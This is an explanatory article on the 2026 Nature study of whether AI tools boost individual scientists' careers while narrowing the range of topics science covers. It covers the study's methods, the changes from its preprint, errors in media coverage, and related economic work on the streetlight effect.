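# Does AI Narrow Science? The Debate over the January 2026 Nature Study by James Evans's Team

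## What the study measured and found

Natural scientists routinely use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, read medical scans and classify satellite images, and more recently to draft and summarise text. Researchers who study science itself, using data on papers, citations and careers, disagree about whether AI makes science as a whole broader or narrower. Some argue that faster tools free scientists to ask new questions. Others argue that AI draws scientists towards problems it already handles well, so that their questions, methods and ideas grow more alike, a trend known as homogenization.

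In January 2026, *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. The team compared natural-science papers that use AI with papers that do not, across 45 years of publications. They found that scientists who use AI publish more, receive more citations and lead projects sooner, but that the AI papers as a group cover a somewhat smaller range of topics. They described this as a seeming paradox, in which AI helps individual scientists but may not help science as a whole.

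### The papers, and how the team picked out the ones that use AI

The data came from OpenAlex, an open database that held 265.7 million research papers in March 2025. The team took English-language journal and conference papers from 1980 to 2025, dropped those with incomplete titles or abstracts, and kept six disciplines: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. That left 41,298,433 papers. Medicine (24.3 million) and biology (18.4 million) are the largest disciplines, and geology (2.4 million) is the smallest. The discipline counts exceed the total because one paper can belong to several disciplines. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields invent most AI methods, and the team wanted to know what happens when other scientists adopt them.

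They divided the period into three eras. The machine learning era runs from 1980 to 2014. The deep learning era, from 2015 to 2022, begins with ResNet, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with very many layers. The generative AI era begins in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, the first widely used large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language.

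The team trained a classifier to identify which of the 41 million papers use AI. They started from BERT, a language model older and much smaller than current ones, which researchers often adapt to sort text into categories. One copy of the model takes a paper's title as input and another takes its abstract; neither uses the full text. Each estimates the probability that the paper involves AI, and the paper's score is the average of the two estimates.

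The team gathered training examples for the classifier in two stages. They first took eight AI journals and conferences, including *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Machine Learning, and labeled the 26,165 papers there that fell within the six disciplines as positives. They used a random 1% of the remaining papers, 291,035 in all, as negatives. Because they considered these labels coarse, they ran the resulting classifier over all of OpenAlex to find more AI venues. They added any venue with over 100 papers and an average AI probability above 80%, and any with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name. Then they trained the model again on 31,311 positives from the longer list and 231,258 negatives. With this method, they did not have to write a list of AI keywords by hand, as earlier researchers had done.

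To check the results, the team drew 220 papers from each discipline, 1,320 in all, and asked twelve people with experience in AI research to label them without seeing the classifier's answers. Three people labelled each paper and the majority decided. They almost always agreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, came to 0.964. Against these human labels the classifier reached an F1-score of 0.875. The F1-score combines precision (P), the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall (R), the share of real AI papers that the classifier catches:

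F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A classifier with precision and recall both at 0.875 would get this score. It would miss one in eight AI papers, and one in eight of the papers it flagged would not be AI papers. Much of the supporting detail is in the supplement to the preprint of the same work, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The scores there range from 0.852 for papers of the machine learning era to 0.896 for those of the deep learning era.

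The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the collection, as AI-augmented. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of such papers rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology. All the findings below compare AI-augmented papers, or their authors, with the rest.

"AI" here mostly means machine-learning methods other than chatbots. Common methods over the whole period include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns in images. Even in the generative era, those two top Hao and colleagues' ranking. Large language models came sixth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in 2025.

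### Output, citations and careers

The team counted scientists as AI users if they had published an AI-augmented paper. AI users published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. (The wording in *Nature* is "3.02 times more", which could strictly mean 4.02 times as many, but the summary from the Data Science Institute at UChicago, Evans's university, uses "3.02 times as many".) The citation gap is smaller for individual papers, with AI-augmented papers receiving 98.70% more citations a year than other papers, or nearly twice as many. AI-augmented papers also appear more often in the most cited quarter of journals.

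Scientists who take up AI may already differ from their colleagues, so the team used matching to reduce any selection effect. It compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts over their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24.45% more citations a year. In a similar match on early output, AI users published 9.61% more papers a year. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. The matched citation advantage of 24% is much smaller than the 384% implied by the headline ratio. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the matched one describes a single year of a career, but it is the better starting point for estimating what AI might do for a given scientist.

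Restricting the comparison to researchers who had published every year for at least ten years changes the results much less. AI users in this group still had 2.41 times as many papers and 4.31 times as many citations as non-users.

For the career results, the team treated a paper's last author as the project's leader. That is the usual convention in these fields, and the team estimated that only 1.58% of papers deliberately list authors alphabetically instead. Scientists count as junior until their first paper as last author, and as established from then on. The team dropped people whose publications all fall within one year, people who started out as last authors, and people still publishing after 2022, whose final status was unclear. This left 2,282,029 careers.

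Junior scientists who used AI had a 45% probability of becoming established, which Hao and colleagues give as 13.64% higher than for those who did not. The statistical support for this result is weaker than for most of the others, with a P value below 0.2 in four of the six disciplines. (Researchers usually ask for 0.05 or less.)

The better-known figure concerns speed. For scientists who did go on to lead a project, the team modelled the wait between first paper and first leadership as an exponential process. In such a process the chance of moving up in the next year is the same however long a person has already waited. If λ (lambda) is the rate at which people move up, the share still waiting after t years is

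S(t) = e^(−λt)

The ordinary average wait under this curve is 1/λ. The team instead took the average over waits longer than one year, which fits with their having dropped everyone whose record spans only a single year. Since time already served makes no difference to the chance of moving up, a scientist who has waited one year can expect to wait another 1/λ on average. The total is therefore

mean time = E[t | t > 1] = 1/λ + 1

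Fitting the curve to the data gave λ = 0.158 for AI users and λ = 0.130 for the rest:

- AI users: 1/0.158 + 1 = 6.33 + 1 = 7.33 years
- Other scientists: 1/0.130 + 1 = 7.69 + 1 = 8.69 years

The published figure for other scientists is 8.70 years, and the small discrepancy comes from rounding λ. The published difference of 1.37 years is between two fitted averages, although the curves follow the data closely (R² is 0.995 for AI users and 0.987 for the others, where 1 is a perfect fit).

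AI papers also have smaller teams, by 1.33 people on average, and most of the difference is in junior researchers. AI papers average 1.99 junior authors, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on non-AI papers, but only 11% fewer established authors. Juniors who use AI tend to advance faster, but each AI project has fewer places for junior researchers.

### How much ground the papers cover

To measure breadth, the team used embeddings to estimate how far apart papers are in subject. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a paper's text as a point in space, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. SPECTER 2.0, a language model trained on scientific literature and its citation links, computes 768 numbers for each paper from its title and abstract.

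With every paper a point, the breadth of a group of papers becomes a matter of geometry. Suppose a sample has n papers at positions p[1], p[2], …, p[n]. The centre of the sample, c, is the average of those positions:

c = (1/n) × (p[1] + p[2] + … + p[n])

Knowledge extent (KE) is the distance from the centre to the paper farthest from it:

KE = max ‖p[i] − c‖, for i from 1 to n

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. For example, suppose three papers lie in two dimensions at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3). Their centre is (2, 1), and their distances from it are 2.24, 4.12 and 2.83. The knowledge extent is 4.12, the distance to the farthest paper, at (6, 0). Hao and colleagues call this quantity a "diameter", but by the formula it is closer to a radius.

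A larger sample is likely to have a larger extent because it has more chances to include an outlying paper. Non-AI papers outnumber AI papers by more than a hundred to one, so comparing the two whole groups would be unfair. Instead, the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 non-AI papers at random from each discipline and computed the extent of each sample. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the median extents.

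The median extent of the AI samples was 4.63% smaller than that of the non-AI samples. If the farthest paper in a typical non-AI sample lies 100 units from the centre, the farthest in a typical AI sample lies about 95 units out. AI papers had the smaller extent in all six disciplines, and in over 70% of the more than 200 subfields into which the team divided them.

The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers. It is not a measurement of science before and after AI arrived.

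Knowledge extent depends only on how far out the farthest paper lies, so the team used knowledge entropy to measure how evenly papers are spread over topics. A hundred papers divided equally among ten topics have high entropy. If 91 of them deal with one topic and the other nine topics get one paper each, entropy is low. AI papers had lower entropy than non-AI papers in every discipline. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that AI research clusters on particular problems within established fields.

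The team checked these results in several ways. The smaller extent and lower entropy both reappeared when they kept only the 23.6 million papers that are also in Web of Science, a more selective database, and when they compressed the 768 dimensions to 135. The smaller extent also held up under a different measure of distance. The team then repeated the comparison on the 4.8 million papers from the generative era alone and found differences in the same direction.

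Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth, measured as knowledge extent, and either its citations or its disruption score. A disruption score is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced its predecessors. The team sees the result as good news for diversity because it suggests a field can cover more topics without losing impact. But the result also gives no sign that broader subfields do better, so the case for breadth has to rest on something other than these two scores.

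### What happens after an AI paper appears

Individual AI papers do not lead to narrower research. The team looked at paper families, each made up of an original paper and the later papers that cite it, and measured how far the family spreads from the original:

KE of a family = max ‖p[i] − p₀‖

Here p₀ is the position of the original paper and p[i] is the position of each paper citing it. Families of AI papers were 3.46% wider on average than families of non-AI papers. Hao and colleagues concluded that individual AI papers do not lead to a smaller range of further work, so this cannot explain why AI research is narrower as a whole.

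They looked for the cause in how the citing papers relate to one another, using a measure they call follow-on engagement. Take an original paper with n later papers citing it. If each of these cited every one that came before it, there would be n(n − 1)/2 citations among them. Let k be the number of citations that actually exist. Follow-on engagement (EG) is the ratio of the two, as a percentage:

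EG = k / [n(n − 1)/2] × 100%

Suppose five papers cite the same original paper. The second could cite the first, the third could cite the first two, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 possible citations. If three of those citations exist, follow-on engagement is 30%. The measure counts only citations between papers, so it doesn't show whether the scientists talk to one another or work together.

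Follow-on engagement was 22% lower for AI papers in relative terms, so a paper family that would have scored 10% scores 7.8%. The team pictures the pattern as a star, with many papers citing one popular original and few citing each other. They argue that in an emerging field, the follow-up papers would form a denser web because scientists would be building on one another's work.

Citations are also spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has nearly all of them. It was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the others. About 22% of AI papers receive 80% of all citations to AI papers.

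Another analysis links low engagement to duplicated work. The team sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In about 52 million of these pairs, one paper also cites the other. The median distance in subject was 18.11% greater for pairs without this link, as one would expect. But the closest unlinked pairs were 76.51% closer together than the closest linked pairs. Hao and colleagues interpret these as scientists doing overlapping work without knowing of each other, and they describe popular AI topics as "lonely crowds". The pairs come from the whole collection rather than from AI research in particular, so the connection to AI depends on the 22% drop in engagement.

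### Why AI papers might cluster

The team attributes the narrowing it found to the availability of data. Most of the methods in the study learn from large numbers of examples, so they are easiest to apply where large datasets already exist. If scientists who use AI move towards such areas, their work will become concentrated there, and questions with little data will get less attention. Hao and colleagues give the origins of natural phenomena as a case where data are necessarily scarce. They worry that science will shift from foundational questions of this kind towards operational ones.

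To test the idea, they counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" occur in the titles and abstracts of papers on each topic, as a stand-in for how much data the topic has. They correlated this frequency with the share of papers on the topic that use AI. The correlation was 0.24 in the machine learning era, 0.36 in the deep learning era and 0.43 in the generative era (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A correlation of 0.43 accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation between topics.

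The team found less support for two other explanations. Researchers might use AI more on topics that were already influential, or on those that funding agencies favour. The team tested the second explanation with 31 million funding acknowledgements. In both tests, every correlation with AI use was below 0.1 in absolute value.

The concentration of AI papers in data-rich topics does not fully explain why they cover less ground, however. In a check reported in the supplement, Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by how much data they have and compared AI with non-AI papers within each tier. The AI papers still covered less ground in every tier. If they were narrower only because they gather in data-rich areas, the gap should have shrunk or vanished in these comparisons. The team rightly presents the result as evidence that the contraction is robust, but it also means that the contraction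 has another cause.

The team acknowledges that concentration has benefits. When many scientists work on the same problem, they can replicate and extend each other's results, and practical solutions may come sooner. But the team worries that science could settle on explanations that are the best only among similar ones, and stop looking for very different ones. As a remedy, they propose using AI to help scientists gather new kinds of data through new instruments and experiments, whereas most current uses analyse existing data.

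### The limits the authors state

The classifier can only find AI use that shows in a title or abstract. A scientist who used a neural network for one step of an analysis and mentioned it only in the methods section would count as a non-user, and so would one who wrote code with ChatGPT and did not mention it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss subtle and unmentioned uses, and that AI may have spread differently in the fields they excluded.

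Evidence on generative AI is limited. Papers from 2023 onwards make up about 12% of the collection and have had little time to gather citations. Hao and colleagues could not repeat the career results for this era because it takes years to see who goes on to lead a project. They call their findings on this era a starting point for future research.

The study's most important limit is that it does not establish causation. The team compared papers and scientists that differ in their use of AI but may also differ in other ways. The authors sometimes use stronger language. They write in the abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, and in the passage on matched scientists they credit AI itself with part of AI users' advantage. In the discussion, though, they write that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact".

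## How the study was reported and what was misreported

The team first released its results in December 2024, 13 months before *Nature* published them, as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 67.9 million papers and found the same basic pattern of faster careers and narrower research. *Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025 and accepted it on 14 November. Several of the best-known numbers in the published paper differ greatly from those in the preprint.

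### How the numbers changed

| | Preprint, December 2024 | *Nature*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers studied | 67,930,490 | 41,298,433 |
| Papers classified as using AI | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| AI users' papers per year, relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| AI users' citations per year, relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| AI users' chance of becoming established | 32.01% higher | 13.64% higher |
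| Average time to leading a project, AI users | 6.84 years | 7.33 years |
| Average time to leading a project, others | 10.90 years | 8.70 years |
| Knowledge extent of AI papers | 4.96% smaller | 4.63% smaller |
| Follow-on engagement for AI papers | 24.40% lower | 22% lower |

Between the preprint and the *Nature* version, the collection shrank by 39% and the number of AI papers by 71%. The team started with 109.8 million research papers in OpenAlex for the preprint and 66.1 million English-language journal and conference papers for *Nature*, which explains part of the drop. But the share of papers classified as using AI also halved, so the make-up of the AI group must have changed as well as its size. The classifier's F1-score barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.875.

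The career results were sensitive to these changes. AI users' advantage in output rose from 67% to about 200%, while their head start in leading projects fell from about four years to 1.37. The results on breadth and engagement barely changed. The narrowing is therefore the more stable finding, although the team used the same embedding model both times, so any flaw in the model would affect both versions.

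The text became more careful too. The preprint has a section headed "Over-concentration of AI research results in redundant innovation", but in *Nature* the team writes of "overlapping research". The published discussion adds a paragraph on limitations, which includes the admission about causation. The published paper also mentions the comparison of scientists with similar early careers, which is missing from the preprint's main text.

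Gizmodo's *AI Could Be Making Scientists Less Creative*, which is still online, is based on the preprint and gives its outdated figures, that AI users publish 67% more papers and are 32% more likely to lead a team. Gizmodo interviewed only Evans. The headline mentions creativity, which neither version of the study measured. The article also says that researchers using AI "shrunk" the ground they covered, which sounds like a finding about individuals, but the study measured groups of papers. A group of researchers can cover less ground by choosing more similar topics, even if none of them works more narrowly than before.

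Evans said that AI users get tenure 2.3 years early in *Are we making AI too human*, an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains. That figure matches neither the preprint nor the paper, though it may come from a version in between. The study also has no data on tenure, only on when a scientist first appears as last author.

### Who covered it, and whom they asked

*Nature* published a commentary and a podcast interview alongside the paper. The Nature Podcast episode *AI can turbocharge scientists' careers* (2026), released on 14 January, features interviews with Evans and with Veda Storey of Georgia State University, who wrote the commentary. Storey found the team's interpretation of its results "too pessimistic". She also thought it was hard to generalise from a study that leaves out mathematics and computer science, and too soon to judge generative AI.

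*Science* also reported the study, according to *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*. Zou interviewed Yong Li, who compared scientists to climbers crowding onto a few known peaks.

In the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Dolgin opened *AI Boosts Research Careers but Flattens Scientific Discovery* by saying that AI was "turning scientists into publishing machines". Besides Evans, Dolgin quoted Luís Nunes Amaral and Catherine Shea, who were not on the team but had refereed the paper. *Nature* thanks them by name at the end of it, together with Giovanni Colavizza and at least one anonymous reviewer. Referees know a paper's methods better than most commentators do, and they are free to disagree with it. But Amaral and Shea had already had a say in whether and how *Nature* published the study, so their comments are not a fresh check on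 it.

Other outlets relied less on outside experts. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) quoted nobody outside the paper. It reported that physicists who use AI receive an average of 183 citations a year, against 51 for those who don't. That ratio of about 3.6 is well below the 4.84 for all six disciplines together. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, quoted David Powers of Flinders University on the challenges of using AI in science, such as hallucinations, but not on the study's findings.

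The American public broadcaster NPR ran a story on 17 February. Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests*, interviewed Evans and Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University. Salzberg talked mainly about AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind tool for predicting how DNA sequences affect gene regulation, which he had found more trouble than it was worth. A DeepMind scientist defended the tool in a statement. NPR did not mention that Evans has a commercial affiliation with Google, which the paper declares as a competing interest. (The paper adds that Google had no role in the study.)

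By spring, writers were citing the study in support of wider arguments. In May, Requarth's essay *AI won't fix a broken system* referred to it in explaining why AI may not speed up science. In June, a column in *Nature* used the study's figures to discuss how AI will affect the questions scientists choose. In September, *Nature*'s *Bland new world* (2026) discussed the broader worry that generative AI is making culture and thought more alike.

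### How citations became collaboration

In Nature's June column, *Will AI spark a scientific renaissance or a diffuse monoculture?*, a researcher who works across algorithm design, biological data and clinical studies uses depression as an example. Decades of research have not settled whether depression is one disorder or several with similar symptoms. Answering this takes clinical assessment, brain imaging, algorithm design and clinical validation, and work often stalls when it passes from one kind of expert to another. The columnist argues that AI can help by letting researchers read and compare methods outside their own field. But once the whole process is easy to automate, people can run it on one dataset after another and produce publishable papers without asking whether the question was a good one. The result would be many studies with similar methods and similar-looking conclusions.

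To support this, the column cites the *Nature* study for a "22% drop in collaboration", which the study did not find. The 22% is the difference in follow-on engagement, which counts citations among papers that cite the same earlier work. Citations between strangers' papers can raise this measure, and colleagues who work together affect it only if their papers cite one another. The study's finding that AI papers have smaller teams would have better supported the columnist's point about small groups.

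China Daily had made a similar mistake in January, when it reported the 22% as a drop in "cross-disciplinary collaboration", although the measure has nothing to do with disciplines.

The team is partly responsible for this confusion. In the abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "decreases scientists' engagement with one another by 22%", and in the methods they say the measure helps quantify "collaboration among papers". A reader who saw only the abstract could easily conclude that scientists had stopped working together. Scimex's *AI tools help scientists' careers advance at the expense of scientific exploration*, a summary for journalists, correctly and plainly said that papers that didn't use AI "tended to cite each other more".

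### Other errors

Physics World wrote that the drop of almost 5% in the range of topics came from a random sample of 10,000 papers, half of which used AI. The team used that sample only to draw a two-dimensional map of the embedding space. The 4.63% figure comes from many smaller samples, which keeps a single unusual paper from skewing the result.

According to NPR, Evans said that this use of AI was preventing scientists from starting new research on problems such as climate change, water scarcity, food insecurity and rare diseases. The study is not evidence for this. The team compared disciplines and subfields, and did not report a decline in research on any of these problems. Environmental science was not among the six disciplines it studied. The paper's example of a neglected area, the origins of natural phenomena, is much more abstract than the problems Evans listed.

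The technology news site Slashdot covered the study on 23 January. Its post, *AI Boosts Research Careers But Flattens Scientific Discovery*, says in the opening sentence that AI users' papers were "on average, less useful". The Spectrum passage that follows contains no such claim, and the study did not measure usefulness. The closest thing it measured was citations, which are a poor guide to usefulness but point the other way, since AI papers receive almost twice as many a year as other papers.

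Some retellings misreported a comparison between two groups of papers as a change over time. Huxley's *AI vs Science*, for example, reports that the range of topics has shrunk by 4.63% "in recent years", under a heading that says science is degrading as a system. AAP wrote that AI shrinks "the number of topics studied", but the study measured knowledge extent, which is a distance and not a count of topics.

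The host of *Nature*'s own podcast made two errors. He described all 41 million papers as "in some way assisted by AI tools", although he later gave the correct figure of about 310,000. He also said that the classifier agreed with the human experts 87.5% of the time, but 87.5% is the F1-score, which leaves out papers that both the classifier and the experts rejected. If 100 papers out of 1,000 use AI, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.875 makes 25 mistakes and agrees with the experts on 97.5% of the papers.

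In the edited programme, Evans added that the 87.5% was higher than the experts' agreement with each other. The published figures contradict this. The experts' kappa was 0.964, and because kappa discounts chance agreement, their raw agreement must have been at least 96.4%.

Many readers also took the study to be about chatbots. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter by a sometime co-author of Evans, is subtitled "Large language models may make science more generic", although its text says the study covers a variety of machine-learning techniques. One Slashdot commenter assumed that "AI" meant large language models and argued that these could not make deep discoveries. Most of the study's evidence is about older methods, so it can't settle whether large language models can make such discoveries.

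The University of Chicago Data Science Institute gave the citation advantage as 4.85 times instead of 4.84. The error is harmless, but AAP's story and Huxley also give 4.85, so their writers probably took the number from publicity material rather than the paper.

### From association to cause

The most common change, and the easiest to miss, was to present a correlation as a cause. The study shows that AI use is associated with narrower research, but many reports said that AI use causes the narrowing. According to Physics World, using AI "collectively leads to a shrinking of research focus". China Daily wrote that AI "leads to a collective narrowing", and AAP that "the technology shrinks the number of topics studied". The causal wording was already in the abstract and the Data Science Institute's summary, which both use the word "shrinks", while the caveat about cause comes only near the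 end of the paper.

The team has made stronger claims in some public statements than in the paper. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary on the project's web page, calls AI "a narrowing force" and the mechanism "straightforward": AI use has shifted to where data are abundant. But the team's own comparison of topics with similar amounts of data showed that the abundance of data cannot be the whole explanation.

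The summary also describes the pattern as increasing with each wave of AI, and Evans told Spectrum that "if anything, it's intensifying". The paper is more cautious about the generative era, and the increase it shows from era to era is in the correlation between AI use and data-rich topics.

Other reports were more careful. Scimex wrote that AI use "is linked to career success" and "could be" encouraging researchers to converge, though its headline is less cautious. Chemistry World included "may" in its headline, *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress*. In Denmark, Brown (2026) wrote in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that the tools "may also be narrowing" the range of questions. Even the June column in *Nature*, despite its problem with the 22% figure, said only that AI use was "linked to" the two declines.

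NPR stated the caveat most directly. Riddle told listeners that because the study analysed existing work, scientists "can't say for sure that AI is the definitive cause". Listeners had heard the causal claim about AI preventing research on climate change and rare diseases only moments earlier.

The podcast, Physics World, China Daily and AAP all reported that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't. None of them mentioned that the gap shrinks to about 10% for papers and 24% for citations when scientists with similar early records are compared.

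## The view that AI rewards scientists at the expense of science

In the strongest version of the argument that the study is alarming, each scientist who takes up AI makes a sensible choice and may well do good work with it, but science as a whole loses because too many scientists make the same choice and leave other problems alone.

### The feedback loop

Evans and his co-authors suspect that AI papers cluster because of a feedback loop. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, a news story for the journal *Science*, describes three steps:

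1. Popular problems lead researchers to build very large datasets.
2. The datasets make AI tools attractive.
3. Successes with AI draw more scientists to the same problems.

The newcomers produce more data, and the loop starts again.

Protein structure is the usual example. Biologists spent decades working out the shapes of proteins in the laboratory and putting the results in shared databases. Google DeepMind used those results to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, and AlphaFold's success made the problem even more attractive. Fengli Xu told Zhao that when star papers like AlphaFold catch scientists' attention, all they think about is how to build on them "and beat other people to doing it".

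Evans made a similar point on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, saying that AI models are used where there are big data, and that big data exist for "problems we already know about". Steven Salzberg, the biologist Riddle interviewed for NPR, attributed the pattern to enthusiasm for the tool: "When you have a hammer, you go around looking for nails".

The evidence for the loop is mixed. The growing correlation between AI use and data-rich topics is what the loop would produce, and the concentration of citations on a small number of AI papers is at least consistent with successes attracting more researchers. But Hao and colleagues did not test whether popular problems attract data, and they found almost no link between AI use and how influential a topic already was. The second finding counts against the loop, because if popularity brought data and data brought AI, influential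 topics should have ended up with noticeably more AI. It doesn't refute the loop, since influence and popularity are not quite the same, but the loop remains a hypothesis for now.

### Why Evans calls it a public goods problem

Evans told Riddle that if all scientists relied on AI to analyse existing data and suggest directions, the result would be "a kind of a public goods problem". A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Exploration in science is a public good in this sense, because a lab that takes up a neglected problem bears the risk of finding nothing, while every other lab can use whatever it finds.

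An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Ten labs each choose between a data-rich problem, where AI helps a lab write three papers, and a neglected problem, where a lab writes only one. The first four labs on the data-rich problem add one discovery each. They use up most of the good results, so each further lab adds 0.1. Each lab on the neglected problem adds 0.8.

| Choice | Papers | Discoveries |
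|---|---|---|
| All ten labs on the data-rich problem | 10 × 3 = 30 | 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.6 |
| Four on the data-rich problem, six on the neglected one | 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18 | 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.8 |

If universities and funders count papers, all ten labs choose the data-rich problem. Science then produces 12 more papers than it would with the split, but only a little over half as many discoveries. A lab that switched problems on its own would add 0.7 discoveries to science but publish one paper instead of three, so no lab has an incentive to switch.

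The same example shows why Evans blames incentives more than algorithms. If universities and funders rewarded each lab for the discoveries it added, the fifth lab would get credit for 0.1 discoveries on the data-rich problem or 0.8 on the neglected one. It would choose the neglected one, even with the same AI tools and data, and so would the five labs after it. AI contributes to the crowding by raising the number of papers that the data-rich problem yields, but this attracts labs only because scientists' careers depend on papers. Evans described the individual scientist's problem to Brown as survival, which means "getting the next grant and getting promoted". He also said that AI's recent history need not be its future. According to the University of Chicago summary of the study, "local incentives" push scientists to optimise what they already know.

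The example depends on its figures. If the neglected problem added only 0.05 discoveries per lab, science would do best with all ten labs on the data-rich one. Some problems are neglected because they are hopeless, or because nobody yet has the means to work on them. Hao and colleagues measured papers, citations and distances between topics, but not discoveries, so their results cannot show which set of figures is closer to the truth. Evans believes returns fall quickly in practice. He told Brown it is fine if some scientists use AI in this way, but that if everybody does, they will compete over ever smaller improvements "until the differences are meaningless".

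He also told Carroll about other research in which his group compared scientists in China and the United States. Individual Chinese scientists moved further between topics over their careers, but China as a whole concentrated on far fewer topics, because people tended to move towards whatever was already popular. American scientists moved less and so kept more separate pockets of research going. If AI makes it easier to change subject, each scientist's range could grow while the range of science as a whole shrinks.

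### How good data can make a group worse off

Economists have studied a similar problem called the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) worked out when accurate data can leave a group of researchers worse off than no data, then tested the idea in a laboratory experiment and on the history of genetics. They study data rather than AI, but the mechanism is close to the one Evans describes, and their evidence about cause and effect is stronger.

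In their model, each researcher picks a project in each of two rounds. A project has a low, medium or high payoff, which nobody knows until someone tries it. After the first round, everyone sees the results and can switch to the best project found so far. Each person who picks a project receives its full value.

Suppose there are five researchers and five projects. (These figures are invented, but the rules are those of the model.) Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. An untried project is therefore worth 3 on average:

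0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3

With no data, the researchers spread out and try all five projects, earning 3 each on average in the first round. The chance that at least one project turns out to be worth 10 is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

and the best of the five is worth 7.97 on average. Over both rounds, each researcher can expect 3 + 7.97 = 10.97.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5. A researcher who picks it twice earns 10. One who explores alone earns 3 on average in the first round, then has a 20% chance of having found a project worth 10 and otherwise falls back on the known one:

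3 + (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 9

Since 10 is more than 9, nobody explores. Everyone earns 10 instead of 10.97, and the chance of finding the best kind of project drops from 67% to zero. In general, with M for the value of the known medium project, H for that of a high one, p for the chance that an untried project is high and E for the average value of an untried project, researchers stay with the known project when

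M − E > p × (H − M)

The left side is what a researcher gives up by exploring in the first round, and the right side is what that researcher can expect to gain in the second. Neither side includes the gain to the other four researchers, so the group explores too little.

In the experiment, groups played an online game of this kind with five options. When Hoelzemann and colleagues revealed an option of medium value, group payoffs fell by 5% and the chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56%, compared with groups that had no data. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. This difference between 5% and 56% matters for the debate about AI because, if narrowing mainly makes breakthroughs rarer, average output may barely fall and counts of papers and citations could stay high.

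For genetics, the team used records on 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019. They compared diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 with diseases for which the early candidates had all been poor. The first group was 16 percentage points less likely to see a major breakthrough afterwards, and the breakthrough came 2.8 years later on average. Because diseases differ in many ways, the team also ran an analysis based on whether humans share a gene with mice. This has little to do with how promising the gene is, but scientists tend to study shared genes earlier because the experiments are cheaper. The second analysis gave the same result.

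The streetlight effect weakened when researchers had to compete for the rewards, both in the experiment and in genetics, because latecomers to a crowded project gained less from joining it. This finding fits the alarmed view less well. Evans and Xu describe AI research as a race, but if only the winners profit, some scientists would probably work on something else. The crowding they fear is most likely where latecomers can still do well, for instance because journals will accept one more small improvement.

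### Scientific monocultures

*Nature* published a sharp warning of this kind in March 2024, before the study appeared. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett examined what scientists had written about the uses they foresaw for AI and found four recurring roles. An AI "Oracle" digests the literature and suggests hypotheses. A "Surrogate" produces stand-in data, such as the answers of simulated survey participants. A "Quant" analyses datasets too large for people to handle, and an "Arbiter" helps judge papers and grant proposals. In each role, scientists hoped AI would make research more productive and more objective.

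Messeri and Crockett compare the likely result to a monoculture in farming. A field planted with a single crop is efficient, but one pest can destroy all of it. They expect AI to produce "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit the tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers used questionnaires more, because they are easy to run online, and measured people's actual behaviour less. Messeri and Crockett also warn of "monocultures of knowers", in which AI takes over work once done by people with different backgrounds and training, and the assumptions of the tools' makers are mistaken for a neutral view.

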